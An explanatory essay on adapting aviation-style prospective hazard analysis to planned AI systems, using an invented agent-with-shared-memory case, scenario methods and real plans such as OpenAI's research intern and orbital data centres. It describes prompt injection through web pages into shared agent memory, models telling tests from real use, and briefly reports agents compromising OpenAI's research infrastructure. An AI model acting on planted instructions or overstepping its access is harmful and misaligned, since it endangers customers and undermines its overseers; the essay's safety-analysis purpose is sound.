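# Finding hazards in planned AI systems before they are deployed

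## What it means to look for hazards before a system exists

Prospective hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could cause harm, done before the harm occurs. The aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing industries have used such methods for decades. Around 2025, researchers began trying them on AI systems that developers had announced but not yet deployed.

Suppose a company publishes plans to release two new features together in the coming year. Its AI agent, a program built around a language model that carries out tasks on its own, will be able to read web pages, and all running copies of the agent will share one memory, so that each can use what the others learn. Web reading alone is acceptable because a hostile page can mislead only the copy that opens it. Shared memory alone is acceptable if its contents come only from staff and trusted customers. An analyst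 would ask whether a sentence planted on a web page could pass through one copy into the shared memory and steer all the others. The analyst would also ask which existing precautions work only because each copy forgets what it learns.

The case is invented, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar real one. When OpenAI launched a web-browsing agent in July 2025, it turned off the agent's memory feature because instructions hidden in web content might extract private data from the memory. The card says the company may revisit that decision. In the invented case, the hazard is instructions entering the memory rather than data leaving it.

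### The basic terms

A *component* is any part of the whole system, whether a model, a tool, a memory, a person, a team, a rule or a piece of infrastructure. Besides the two components in the announcement, the invented case includes the person at the company who decides what may enter the memory and the person, if there is one, who reads the entries.

A *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible for a system, or those affected by it, consider unacceptable, such as a stranger receiving a customer's private documents. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under unfavourable conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines both terms in much the same way in its study of coding agents inside an AI company. In the case here, the hazard is a memory that holds an outsider's instructions while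 every copy treats the entries as reliable notes. The instructions may stay there for weeks before a copy with access to customer documents looks them up, and during that time the company can still prevent the loss.

The *JSSI Future Hazards Working Group Report* (2000), written for the Joint Aviation Authorities, a body of European regulators, adopts a definition of *risk* that combines the probability of a hazard with the magnitude of its consequences. An analyst can therefore be sure of a hazard but have very little idea of the risk, as is common with new AI systems. Carlucci and colleagues considered quantitative modelling for cases in which people lose control of an AI system. They rejected it because there is no established way to break such an event into steps with probabilities, and the historical rate of catastrophic cases is zero.

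A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent a hazard or limit its effects, such as testing, review, monitoring or shutdown. Suppose the company's operators restart any copy that behaves oddly. This safeguard depends on a *safety assumption*, a claim about the system or its surroundings that must be true for the safeguard to work. Here the assumption is that a restarted copy starts clean. Once the copies share a memory, the restarted copy reads the same planted instructions and goes wrong again, even though nobody has changed the safeguard itself. The aviation working group thought failures of this type were very common. It estimated in its report that roughly 70 per cent of design-related accidents follow from a change in the assumptions behind the design, but it gave the figure in passing and didn't show how it was calculated.

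A *scenario* is a description of one possible future system and its setting, specific enough for an analyst to treat it as if it existed. "Agents with a shared memory" is too vague. It becomes specific enough if we add that there are five thousand copies of the agent, that any copy can write to the memory without review, and that the copies can open the documents of the customers they work for. An analyst can then trace where a single sentence would end up in the system.

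Other fields use some of these words differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization, in which a hazard is a source of potential harm, such as high voltage, and a safeguard is called a "control". Aviation's definition of a hazard includes events as well as states.

### Three ways of finding hazards

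*Transformational Phenomena as Predictors of Aircraft Accidents* (Smith, den Hertog and Roelen, 2016) compares three approaches to finding hazards in aviation. The *historic* approach is to investigate accidents and incidents after they happen, to prevent similar ones. The *diagnostic* approach is to search the large collections of safety reports that pilots, controllers and mechanics file for precursors, which are events that did no harm but resemble the early stages of an accident. The *prognostic* approach is to look for hazards that future changes inside or outside aviation will bring, so that somebody can act before the hazards appear.

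Organised work on the prognostic approach began in Europe in 1999. The Joint Aviation Authorities had started a safety programme in 1998. An American team of regulators and industry was already leading the work on past accidents, and the Europeans took the lead on future hazards. In May 1999 they set up a working group with members from Airbus, Boeing, NASA, the American and European authorities, and other organisations. The group first met that October. Over six meetings it agreed on a method and a catalogue of nearly 150 "areas of change", descriptions of changes that could affect safety, recorded before the specific hazards were identified. The group became the Future Aviation Safety Team, and the International Civil Aviation Organization later adopted the three-part scheme. Smith and colleagues, who report this, were members of the team from the beginning.

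The working group argues for a separate approach because methods that learn from data need existing data, and when a change occurs there are none about its effects. Where nothing has changed, investigators have had time to collect and examine the record. Hazards that nobody has yet identified are therefore likely to follow from a change, so the sensible place to look is the list of changes. JAA names several conditions under which this kind of analysis applies, including the introduction of new systems and an expected large change in operating conditions. A major AI release will often meet both of these.

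In the same report, the group uses "future hazard" to mean one that nobody has identified. Such a hazard may already exist, so looking ahead can reveal faults in today's system as well as in future ones. The group also wanted its work to count as data-driven even though it had no data, so it treated expert opinion as data if a structured method had produced it. This broad definition of data relies mostly on the method, and even a good method cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack.

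The two approaches that rely on records have less evidence to draw on in AI than in aviation. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many public databases of AI incidents depend on voluntary reports and so may over-represent whatever attracted public attention. Even a complete database would not cover kinds of failure that have not happened yet, so a developer who combines web reading and shared memory for the first time cannot look up how often the combination has gone wrong. Incident reporting would still help a great deal with hazards that recur.

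### Why testing a finished model is not enough

AI developers mostly look for danger by testing trained models. They give a model sets of tasks or ask specialists to attack it, then examine what it does. Prospective analysis has to begin earlier, when there may be nothing to test. The company in the opening case has a browser tool and perhaps a design for the memory, but it does not yet have several thousand copies writing to that memory while strangers try to plant instructions in it.

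Waiting for the model would not be enough either, because many hazards are properties of the whole system. Carlucci and colleagues note that in other safety-critical industries, hazards can arise from interactions between components even when no single component has failed. In an AI company, the relevant components include the people who review an agent's work, the monitoring software, and the policies that govern both. Tests of the model leave these out. Ziosi and colleagues find that most current assessments examine isolated models, while many harms emerge only after somebody has built the model into an application and deployed it at scale.

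One set of tests of OpenAI's agent used web content designed to make it fetch private data and send it out. The model resisted in 67 per cent of cases, against 75 per cent for one version of the company's earlier browsing agent. The cases were deliberately hard, and OpenAI warns that the results cover only the model's behaviour. How often the product would leak data also depends on automated filters, the confirmations it requests from users, limits on its network access, and whether it has a memory to leak from. OpenAI also judged that a successful attack could do more damage than in previous launches because the agent had more tools available at the same time, a risk that testing the model alone would not have revealed.

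The company should assemble the whole product and test it before release, because analysis on paper cannot show how often a failure occurs. But somebody first has to think of checking whether a sentence can pass from one copy to another through the memory. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tests before deployment cannot cover every way a system will fail, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. They add that problems are hard to fix after deployment because the fix disrupts whatever has come to depend on the system. The memory is easiest to redesign before it is built. Model tests and system analysis answer different questions, and Carlucci and colleagues recommend using them together.

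### Acting before the evidence arrives

The International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research by more than a hundred experts, calls the underlying difficulty the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Acting early may lead to unnecessary or ineffective measures, which Bengio and colleagues add can become entrenched. Society may be left exposed if action waits for clear evidence. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, goes further and says that waiting can even make mitigation impossible.

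Prospective analysis makes the dilemma less severe without removing it. It can help a developer identify where an easy, reversible measure would be enough, as when OpenAI launched its agent without memory, a feature it could add later. But users went without that feature. A precaution that works also leaves very little evidence that it was needed. As long as the memory stays off, nobody will learn from experience whether attackers would have stolen data from it.

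The *Singapore Consensus* says prospective analysis is often necessary for risks that have not yet materialised. The techniques it lists include scenario analysis, threat modelling (working out how an attacker or a fault could cause harm), probabilistic risk assessment, structured polling of experts, and diagrams of causes and effects. It notes that these techniques are used in nuclear safety, cybersecurity and flight control, and that they played a part in past debates over smoking and the ozone layer. It finds that they are not yet widely used in AI risk assessment. It also calls for system safety assessment, which checks whether a system keeps working as intended when people make mistakes, insiders turn hostile or a technical part fails.

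A year later, in mid-2026, AI risk assessment still made little use of the prospective techniques, and audits of the safety of whole systems and of the organisations that run them were uncommon. Ziosi and colleagues describe the use of system-safety engineering and related methods in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, as "comparatively limited". They also find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and give less systematic attention to the setting where it will be used.

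Bengio and colleagues list system safety analysis among the available methods, including STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is used to search a system's control loops for actions that would be unsafe. The uses they cite for system safety analysis come from the research literature, whereas for threat modelling they cite developers such as Meta and Anthropic. They also caution that evidence on how well any current AI risk management works in practice remains limited, so the established methods have no strong record that would favour them over newer ones.

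Developers can try these methods on a small scale. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) urges developers to state in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis method they use. It proposes that those without one assign one or two people to a trial on a single threat. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks. The analysts would still need time from colleagues who know the design and its deployment in detail. One purpose of the trial is to find out what resources the whole exercise requires.

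### A conditional question

Prospective hazard analysis belongs with scenario planning rather than forecasting. Bengio and colleagues list forecasting, which predicts events or trends from past and present data, separately from scenario planning, which develops plausible futures and examines how risks would arise in them. In prospective hazard analysis, the analyst asks what would go wrong if the company carried out its plan, and doesn't need to predict that the company will do so.

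The difference affects what counts as a mistake. If the company in the opening case drops the shared memory, a forecaster who expected its release was wrong, but the analyst who found that one web page could steer every copy was not, and that finding may have prompted the change. The analyst would be wrong if the scenario misdescribed the plan, or if a web page could not influence the copies through the shared memory. The search for hazards can proceed without forecasts, but they help decide which hazards to deal with first, because a hazard in a system that is likely to appear next year deserves attention before one in a system that may never be built.

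The analyst first collects published plans, which are public statements by developers, operators or governments of what they intend to build or deploy, and turns them into scenarios. For each scenario, the analyst lists the safeguards in use today and checks whether the assumptions behind them would still hold. The analyst then looks for hazards, above all interaction hazards, which exist only when certain components are all present. The list is usually longer than anyone can act on, so the analyst ranks the hazards and decides which need action now and which need watching. The last step is validation, in which other analysts repeat the work to see whether they reach similar results. In time, everyone can also compare the listed hazards with what actually happened.

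## Turning published plans into scenarios

Analysts outside a company seldom see its design documents, and the people inside may not have written them yet, but both can start from what developers publish. Masson and Morier (2012) recommend this for aviation in *Methodology to Assess Future Risks*. In their method, developed at the European Aviation Safety Agency, analysts read the visions, programmes and research agendas of the organisations that will shape the future system, such as the European Commission, NASA and aircraft manufacturers. The documents must cover the same period as the analysis.

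AI developers publish several kinds of document that an analyst can use in this way. A product roadmap lists features and rough dates but seldom explains how the features will connect. A system card, published when a model or product is released, can also show what the developer has left out for the time being, as OpenAI's card did for its agent's memory feature. In a safety framework, the developer commits to certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of capability, so the analyst can work out which restrictions a future model would probably run under. Licence filings, such as an application to build a data centre or connect it to the grid, give a site, a size and a date. The analyst can use them to help estimate how many copies of a model could run, but not what the copies will be doing. Executives also announce goals in interviews and posts, and these are often the most ambitious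 plans and the easiest to abandon.

### Grading plans by firmness

Some of these plans bind the developer much more than others, so the analyst assigns each plan one of four grades for firmness. A plan is *funded and under construction* when the developer has spent money and outsiders can see the work, as with a half-built data centre. It is *committed* when the developer would lose something by backing out, perhaps because it has signed a contract or promised customers a release date. A *stated goal* is something the developer wants, possibly by a certain date, but could easily drop. *Speculation* covers anything the developer is only considering and anything outsiders expect it to do. OpenAI's remark that it may revisit its decision about the agent's memory is speculation.

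The analyst should grade each element of a plan separately, because parts of the same announcement often deserve different grades. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* covers both a research goal and an expansion of computing power. Any data centre already under construction gets the top grade, however the research turns out.

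Firmness is also different from likelihood. It measures how hard it would be for the developer to back out, and a fully committed developer can still fail. The analyst therefore has to judge separately whether the developer will try and whether the attempt will succeed.

OpenAI's goals for automating its own research are a good test of the scale. In late October 2025, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted a summary of a livestream (reproduced in *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI had set internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips used to train and run large models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal". On that wording, both items are stated goals.

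Press coverage made the dates sound firmer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had given the same dates on the livestream, and The Information described them as a "very specific prediction" of what the company expected to have. Finding the original wording before grading anything is useful because other people can easily report a goal as a forecast.

OpenAI reached the first goal on time. *‘We now have an AI research intern’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced this on 6 September 2026 and that Altman repeated it at its developer conference later that month. Altman's original post did not define "intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the word for a system that works under people's direction and can handle clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

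A scenario needs more detail than whether OpenAI met its goal, and the company has published some. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives later figures. In October 2026 agents completed 35 per cent of tasks of this length without human intervention, up from 13 per cent in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the figure rose from 23 to 46 per cent. The rate also depended heavily on the type of work. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An analyst can now treat the intern as a component of today's system whose strengths and need for supervision are known.

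OpenAI's stated goal is still to have an automated researcher by March 2028, working under human supervision, and it reports strong progress. It also admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Fortune (2026) highlighted this admission. The company has promised to slow or stop development if it cannot sufficiently safeguard a system. An analyst would therefore want at least three scenarios for 2028: the automated researcher arrives on time, it arrives late, or OpenAI has it but holds it back.

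The third scenario can draw on events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and for two weeks it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to deploy. In August it found preliminary evidence that a new model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop. A scenario in which the company pauses one model should therefore allow for its researchers and chips moving to other work.

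Promoting all of OpenAI's stated goals because the company met this one would be a mistake. One success is a very small sample, and the goal for 2028 is much harder.

### Aviation's catalogue of changes

Developers' plans leave out many changes that matter to safety. The company with the shared memory might publish its release date, but not how experienced the staff who watch the agents will be or what new tools attackers will have by then. The Future Aviation Safety Team, which began work in Europe in 1999, keeps a catalogue of such changes so that analysts don't have to think of them from scratch.

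The Future Aviation Safety Team compiled the first list of these areas of change at workshops in 1999 and left out any hazards that might follow from them. The team's handbook, *The FAST Approach to Discovering Aviation Futures and Associated Hazards* (2009), sorts the entries into eleven categories: aircraft, maintenance, operations, crew, passengers, organisations, authorities, air navigation, airports, environment and space operations. The entries concern changes 5 to 20 years ahead, and the team planned to review them every two or three years. They include new materials and cockpit automation, but also airline mergers, pilot education and the transfer of a regulator's checks to outside companies.

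The handbook explains this wide range with a manufacturer's study from the mid-1990s. The study covered accidents in which an aircraft's systems played a part or could have prevented the accident but didn't. In about 70 per cent of them, the original design assumptions no longer suited the situation, for example because airlines used the aircraft differently or different people worked on them. The working group's own estimate of 70 per cent probably comes from this study.

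An equivalent entry for AI might be "companies let agents write to memories that other agents read". Someone who follows the market could write that without knowing how any company's agents work. Security specialists, product designers and regulators could each ask what the change would do to their own system. Limiting the list to changes with known hazards would leave out most of the changes analysts still need to examine.

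The team's method has ten steps and starts with a customer, who is the person or organisation proposing a change to the aviation system. The customer and the team agree on the scope of the study and assemble at most eight to ten experts, who should include engineers, people with operational experience and specialists in human factors. The customer then briefs the experts on the planned future. For a general idea, such as a new technology or business model, the briefing is a short paper on its main features. For a sequence of events, such as a flight under new traffic rules, the customer writes narratives from the viewpoints of the people involved, including pilots, controllers and maintenance staff, and marks the points where events could go differently.

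At this stage the experts can list the hazards of the plan itself, as they would in a conventional preliminary analysis. They then go through the catalogue and pick out the changes relevant to the plan, asking whether each one would make a safeguard ineffective, erode operators' skills, or create conditions that the design assumptions don't cover. They do not look for hazards while choosing. Next, they examine how the selected changes could interact with the plan and with each other, and add to or rewrite the list of hazards. If time permits, they also return to the changes they set aside, in case one could contribute to a rare but very serious hazard.

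If the customer wants it, the experts also consider safeguards and how the same changes might weaken them. They finish with recommendations and watch items (observable signs of which future is coming about), and report to both the customer and the team.

All this takes three to six months, with meetings of about four days held a month apart. That suits an industry that plans aircraft decades ahead. In AI, the rate at which OpenAI's agents completed the longer tasks unaided nearly tripled in the seven months from March to October 2026, so a study of that length could be out of date by the time it ends. An AI company would need to review its catalogue much more often and run shorter studies. The Future Aviation Safety Team no longer has a formal mandate, but former members continue the work with support from NASA and the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, and have since compared old entries with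 fatal accidents.

### The European method in four steps

A catalogue and a set of graded plans don't yet describe a system that anyone can analyse. Masson and Morier worked with the Future Aviation Safety Team on how to turn such material into a system description. In their view, the main difficulty is that nobody can predict the future system with enough certainty to describe it. The analyst therefore describes a possible system and its surroundings, and assesses that system as if it existed, rather than trying to assess "future risks" directly.

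The analyst first writes the most likely scenarios, each combining nearly certain changes with uncertain ones. Masson and Morier's examples of nearly certain changes are a new way of managing flight paths and a shared information system for air traffic, both already on the way. Their uncertain examples are fuel prices and demographics. For the AI company, every scenario would include the browser tool and the memory if the company is already building them. The scenarios would differ in who can write to the memory and whether anyone checks the entries.

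The firmness grades help with this sorting. Elements that are funded and under construction can go into every scenario, while stated goals should appear in only some. Speculative elements should get a scenario only when the possible harm is severe enough to justify the work.

Masson and Morier also ask analysts to record their assumptions about three periods: current operation, the transition, and normal operation after the change. The transition is easy to forget. For a few weeks, some of the company's copies might use the shared memory while others don't, and operators restarting a misbehaving copy might not know which type it is.

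In step two the analyst assigns a likelihood to each scenario and to "all other scenarios". These likelihoods add up to one because the future must match either one of the descriptions or none of them. In step three the analyst assesses each described scenario as if it were certain to occur. This keeps arguments about likelihood out of the search for hazards and ensures that unlikely scenarios are searched as carefully as the others. The analyst weights the results by likelihood only in step four.

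Suppose the loss in question is that a stranger obtains a customer's private documents during the first year after release. The analysts might arrive at these invented figures:

| Scenario | Likelihood | Chance of the loss in this scenario | Contribution to the total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Only staff write to the memory | 0.5 | 2% | 1 point |
| Every copy writes, and a filter checks the entries | 0.3 | 10% | 3 points |
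| Every copy writes, and nothing checks the entries | 0.1 | 40% | 4 points |
| All other scenarios | 0.1 | unknown | 0 to 10 points |

The described scenarios contribute 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 8% to the total chance of the loss. The remaining 10% of the probability covers scenarios that nobody has described, so nobody can assess how likely the loss is in them. They would add nothing if the loss were impossible in all of them and 10 percentage points if it were certain, so the total chance is between 8% and 18%.

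Dropping the last row and dividing 8 by 0.9, which gives 8.9 per cent, assumes that the undescribed futures are as dangerous on average as the described ones. The analysts would be claiming to know something about futures they haven't thought of.

Whether the range is too wide depends on the decision. Whatever the missing scenarios contain, the plan fails if the company's limit is a 5 per cent chance of the loss and passes if the limit is 20 per cent. If the limit is 10 per cent, the analysts can't tell, and they should describe more of what is missing. Suppose they add a scenario in which the company drops the memory but lets the copies send each other messages, with a likelihood of 0.06 and a 5 per cent chance of the loss. That adds 0.3 percentage points to the known part and leaves a likelihood of 0.04 undescribed, which narrows the range to between 8.3 and 12.3 per cent.

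The scenario without any checks has a likelihood of only 0.1 but accounts for half of the known total. Anyone who analysed only the most likely scenario would have reported a 2 per cent chance. The company may also want to rule out unchecked writing altogether, which it can do without determining any of the likelihoods.

The result depends on the accuracy of its inputs, which are mostly expert judgement. If the analysts move 0.1 of likelihood from the first row to the third, the known part rises from 8 to 11.8 per cent. Masson and Morier acknowledge that there are no historical probabilities for future systems, and they warn that a single number may not capture the risk and can convey too much confidence. The likelihoods are even harder to set when several developers' plans compete.

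A scenario detailed enough to analyse will almost never happen exactly as written. If each likelihood referred only to the exact scenario described, nearly all the likelihood would belong to "all other scenarios". The procedure therefore makes sense only if each scenario stands for a family of similar futures. In the example, the third row has to cover every future in which all copies write without checks, whether there are three thousand copies or six thousand. The analysts should define each family in a sentence or two and make sure that no future fits more than one.

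The likelihoods also need regular revision. Masson and Morier want analysts to repeat the assessment as conditions change, and they compare the passage of time to a zip that closes many possible futures into a single past. In November 2025 an analyst would have needed one scenario in which OpenAI had its research intern by the following autumn and another in which it didn't, but by October 2026 only one of them was still possible.

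### Combining variables or writing one storyline

One European and one American group have built AI scenarios in very different ways. In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether automated research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control advanced AI.

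A longer procedure lay behind the two dimensions. CFG started with 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI and cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. Each became a yes-or-no variable with a written definition. "Automated AI R&D", for instance, means that agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, even if nobody uses them for it. The nine variables give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with 20 outside experts.

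Working through combinations forces the analyst to consider futures that nobody would have thought to write about. Which scenarios remain, though, depends mostly on the filtering. Ruling out a single pair of values removes a quarter of the combinations, 128 of the 512. CFG ruled out an escalating rivalry between the US and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would probably not escalate without the rapid gains such research brings. This is disputable, because governments can also race for a capability that nobody has yet. CFG also defines a "narrow" American lead over China inconsistently, as less than one year in its list of variables but as at least one year where it explains why it rejected a combination.

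CFG left out futures in which powerful openly available models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered futures with misuse more useful to policymakers, and it says that low likelihood was not the reason for the omission. That is reasonable for its purpose, but anyone applying the European method to these scenarios would have to include the omitted futures under "all other scenarios", where their share could be large. CFG also chose not to give likelihoods, to focus readers on the decisions that lead to each future. An analyst can therefore apply step three to its scenarios but would have to supply the numbers for steps two and four.

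The scenarios' projections have varied in accuracy. In "Plateau", coding agents become routine in software teams by mid-2026, as they did, but progress in capabilities levels off by the end of that year, which did not happen. CFG had warned that even a month or two could change the projections substantially.

CFG's variables are too broad for hazard analysis. Knowing that one company leads the field doesn't tell an analyst who can write to that company's shared memory. But the same technique works with design choices. Three yes-or-no questions cover much of the invented case: can the copies write to the memory, does a person review what they write, and can the copies open customers' documents? The answers give eight combinations, but the review question applies only if the copies can write, so just six are distinct, and an analyst can examine them all.

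The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, works with a single detailed storyline. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) challenges anyone with a policy proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting on their incentives. The group argues that these questions reveal problems in many proposals.

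The group was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers. It noticed that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. It added a crash programme to develop the technology earlier in the story, and changed its view of what governments should do first. The group could easily have overlooked the missing technology in an abstract case for a pause, but had to account for it when putting dates on events.

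The technique works on safeguards as well as on policies. Suppose the company with the shared memory proposes that a person will review every entry before other copies can read it. Writing out an ordinary day exposes the problem with this proposal. If each of the five thousand copies writes 20 entries a day, there are 100,000 entries to review. At half a minute per entry, that takes more than 800 hours a day, or over a hundred full-time reviewers. Either the company hires them, or the reviewers start approving entries unread, or somebody replaces them with an automatic filter.

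Passing this test shows only that a proposal helps in at least one plausible future, not that it is good. The AI Futures Project compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a construction firm that bids for a contract. The group also accepts that someone may reject the storyline itself, in which case the two sides at least know which future they disagree about. For example, a person who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI may favour a liability law that would do little in a story about a company losing control of its own system.

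The two techniques complement each other. Combining variables gives the analyst some assurance of having considered a wide range of futures, but each combination is only a list of yeses and noes until somebody works out what would happen in it. A storyline supplies that detail, but only for one future. An analyst with enough time would use combinations to choose the scenarios and then write a short storyline for each.

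### When detail makes a story too convincing

The usual objection to detailed scenarios is that they seem more likely than they are. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, because the detail also has to come true. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 33 per cent chance. Yet each added step may make the story seem more believable to a reader. Psychologists call this the *simulation heuristic*, the tendency to judge an event more likely when it is easy to imagine.

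The AI Futures Project concedes the point and adds others. A scenario doesn't show which of its parts the writers are confident about, and the writers may become more confident while still confused about whatever they glossed over. The group thinks the biggest risk may be that people fixate on one scenario and prepare for nothing else. It replies that vague arguments leave even more confusion, and that outside reviewers can find some of what remains. It also recommends that writers produce several scenarios and prefer policies that work in many of them.

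I think the reply succeeds for the search for hazards but is weaker for the weighting. Whether the described system has a path from a web page to the shared memory doesn't depend on how likely the system is. But if analysts set the likelihoods after weeks of work on a vivid storyline, they will probably overestimate its likelihood, and that error will directly affect the total.

The analysts can reduce this problem by setting the likelihoods from the one- or two-sentence definition of each family of futures before anyone writes the detailed version, or by asking people who haven't read the storylines to set them. They can also mark each element of a storyline with its firmness grade, so that a reader can see that the memory is under construction and the five thousand copies are only a goal.

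## Plans that compete or depend on one another

Several developers usually plan the same kind of system at once, and their designs differ in ways that affect safety. One company may give its agents a shared memory while a rival installs agents on customers' computers. Before writing a scenario, the analyst has to decide whose system it describes and whether the other companies' systems exist in it too.

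### Four ways to treat rival plans

The easiest option is to invent a *generic developer*, a composite that stands for the whole industry, as in the study of coding agents by Carlucci and colleagues. A small team can finish such an analysis, and no company has to reveal its design. But the composite may describe a system that nobody is building. This can easily happen with safety promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from high-risk industries. The median score was 18 per cent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would score 54 per cent. An analyst who built a generic developer from those practices would credit it with much stronger safeguards than any real company had promised.

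A separate analysis for each developer avoids this problem and gives each company results about its own design. But it multiplies the work, and outsiders often lack the details they need. None of the analyses will cover hazards that arise between two companies' systems.

A third approach is to analyse what the plans have in common once, as a core, and then examine only what each plan adds or changes. This avoids a lot of repetition, but an addition can undermine a conclusion about the core. For example, if every company can restart a misbehaving agent, the core analysis would include restarting as a safeguard, but restarting does not work for the company whose agents share a memory. The analyst therefore has to check the core's conclusions again for each plan.

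Finally, the analyst can write a joint scenario in which several plans go ahead in the same world. This is the only approach that can reveal hazards between companies, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three plans give four combinations of two or more, and nine plans give 502. Nine plans give 36 pairs alone, so the analyst should start with companies whose systems exchange data or rely on the same supplier.

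Three invented plans show the difference. In all three, a company lets its agents open customers' documents and send messages. Company A's agents read the web and share one memory. Company B's agents write guides for public websites and check each claim by asking another company's assistant. Company C's agents run on customers' own computers and keep working without a connection to the company.

| Hazard | A alone | B alone | C alone | A and B together |
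|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent can send a private document to an outsider without a check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The shared memory holds an outsider's instructions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A faulty version keeps running where the company cannot reach it | No | No | Yes | No |
| An agent accepts a false claim because a copy of the same claim confirms it | No | No | No | Yes |

In the last hazard, one of B's agents publishes a guide that gives the wrong dose for a garden pesticide. A's agents read the guide and store the dose in their memory. Later, before using the same dose, another of B's agents asks A's assistant whether it is right. The assistant finds the dose in that memory and confirms it. B's check relied on the assistants it asked having learned about pesticides from another source.

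A generic developer with only the features that all three plans share would have the first hazard and none of the others. One with every feature from the plans would have the first three, but it would also combine a shared memory with offline computers, so the analyst would spend time on hazards in a product nobody has proposed. Separate analyses would find the first three hazards but report the document problem three times. A core with variants would find the same three with less work. Only the joint scenario includes the false confirmation, which neither A nor B could find by examining its own system. A sensible compromise is to use a core with variants for most of the work and add joint scenarios for a few pairs.

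Rival plans can both go ahead, so an analyst estimating likelihoods has to do so for combinations of outcomes, such as "A only", "B only", "both" and "neither".

### Making teams argue for rival futures

People who work on a plan tend to expect it to succeed. Masson and Morier suggest countering this with a form of war-gaming. Participants split into three or four teams, and each team works out the strategies and actions that one of the competing concepts might produce. The exercise usually looks one or two years ahead, much less than most aviation planning, so it suits AI well.

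The teams compete because decision-makers tend to ignore evidence against what they already believe, including signs of an unlikely future that would upset their safety strategy. A team that has to win with a rival concept has a motive to look for that evidence. At company A, a team playing company C might argue that customers will refuse to expose their documents to a shared memory, and that A will respond by offering an offline version. A's safety staff would then have to consider copies that they cannot update, which they had regarded as someone else's responsibility.

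A separate workshop procedure in the same guidance makes it harder for a senior person's preferred future to become everyone's. Each participant writes down the changes they expect, desire and fear before anyone speaks, and the group later votes blind on which matter most.

Masson and Morier support the contest with an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, which is much weaker evidence than a trial comparing teams that played with teams that didn't. Teams can also play a rival only as well as they understand it. But the method is cheap, and an unconvincing strategy does little harm if the analysts treat it as an idea for a scenario rather than a prediction.

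### Orbital data centres

Plans to put AI data centres in orbit are a good real example, because the companies agree on the general idea but disagree about almost everything else. The satellites would carry AI chips and run on solar power. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. Operators would also avoid the queues for grid connections.

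In May 2026, *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026) listed nine plans for orbital data centers, ranging from a handful of satellites to a million. SpaceX had applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for the million-satellite constellation, called Starmind, on 30 January (FCC, 2026). The FCC approved it on 25 November. Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* that the FCC had not yet approved any competitor's application. The table combines these sources with later news about each company.

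| Developer | Largest published plan | In orbit | FCC approval for the constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1,000,000 satellites | No Starmind satellite yet; first planned for late 2027 | Granted November 2026 |
| Starcloud | 88,000 satellites | One demonstration satellite as of May 2026 | Not yet |
| Blue Origin | 51,600 satellites | None as of May 2026 | Not yet |
| Google, with Planet | 81 satellites, in a reference design | One prototype | Not yet |
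| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | 2,800 satellites | 12 as of May 2026 | Not a US plan |

The late-2027 date comes from Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform redesigned for space with SpaceX, as Jewett (2026) reports in *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*. The first satellite is therefore a firmer plan than the million satellites, which remain a stated goal. The licence does little to change this, because SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch one satellite, until 2035 to launch a tenth of the total, until 2038 to launch half and until 2040 to launch the rest.

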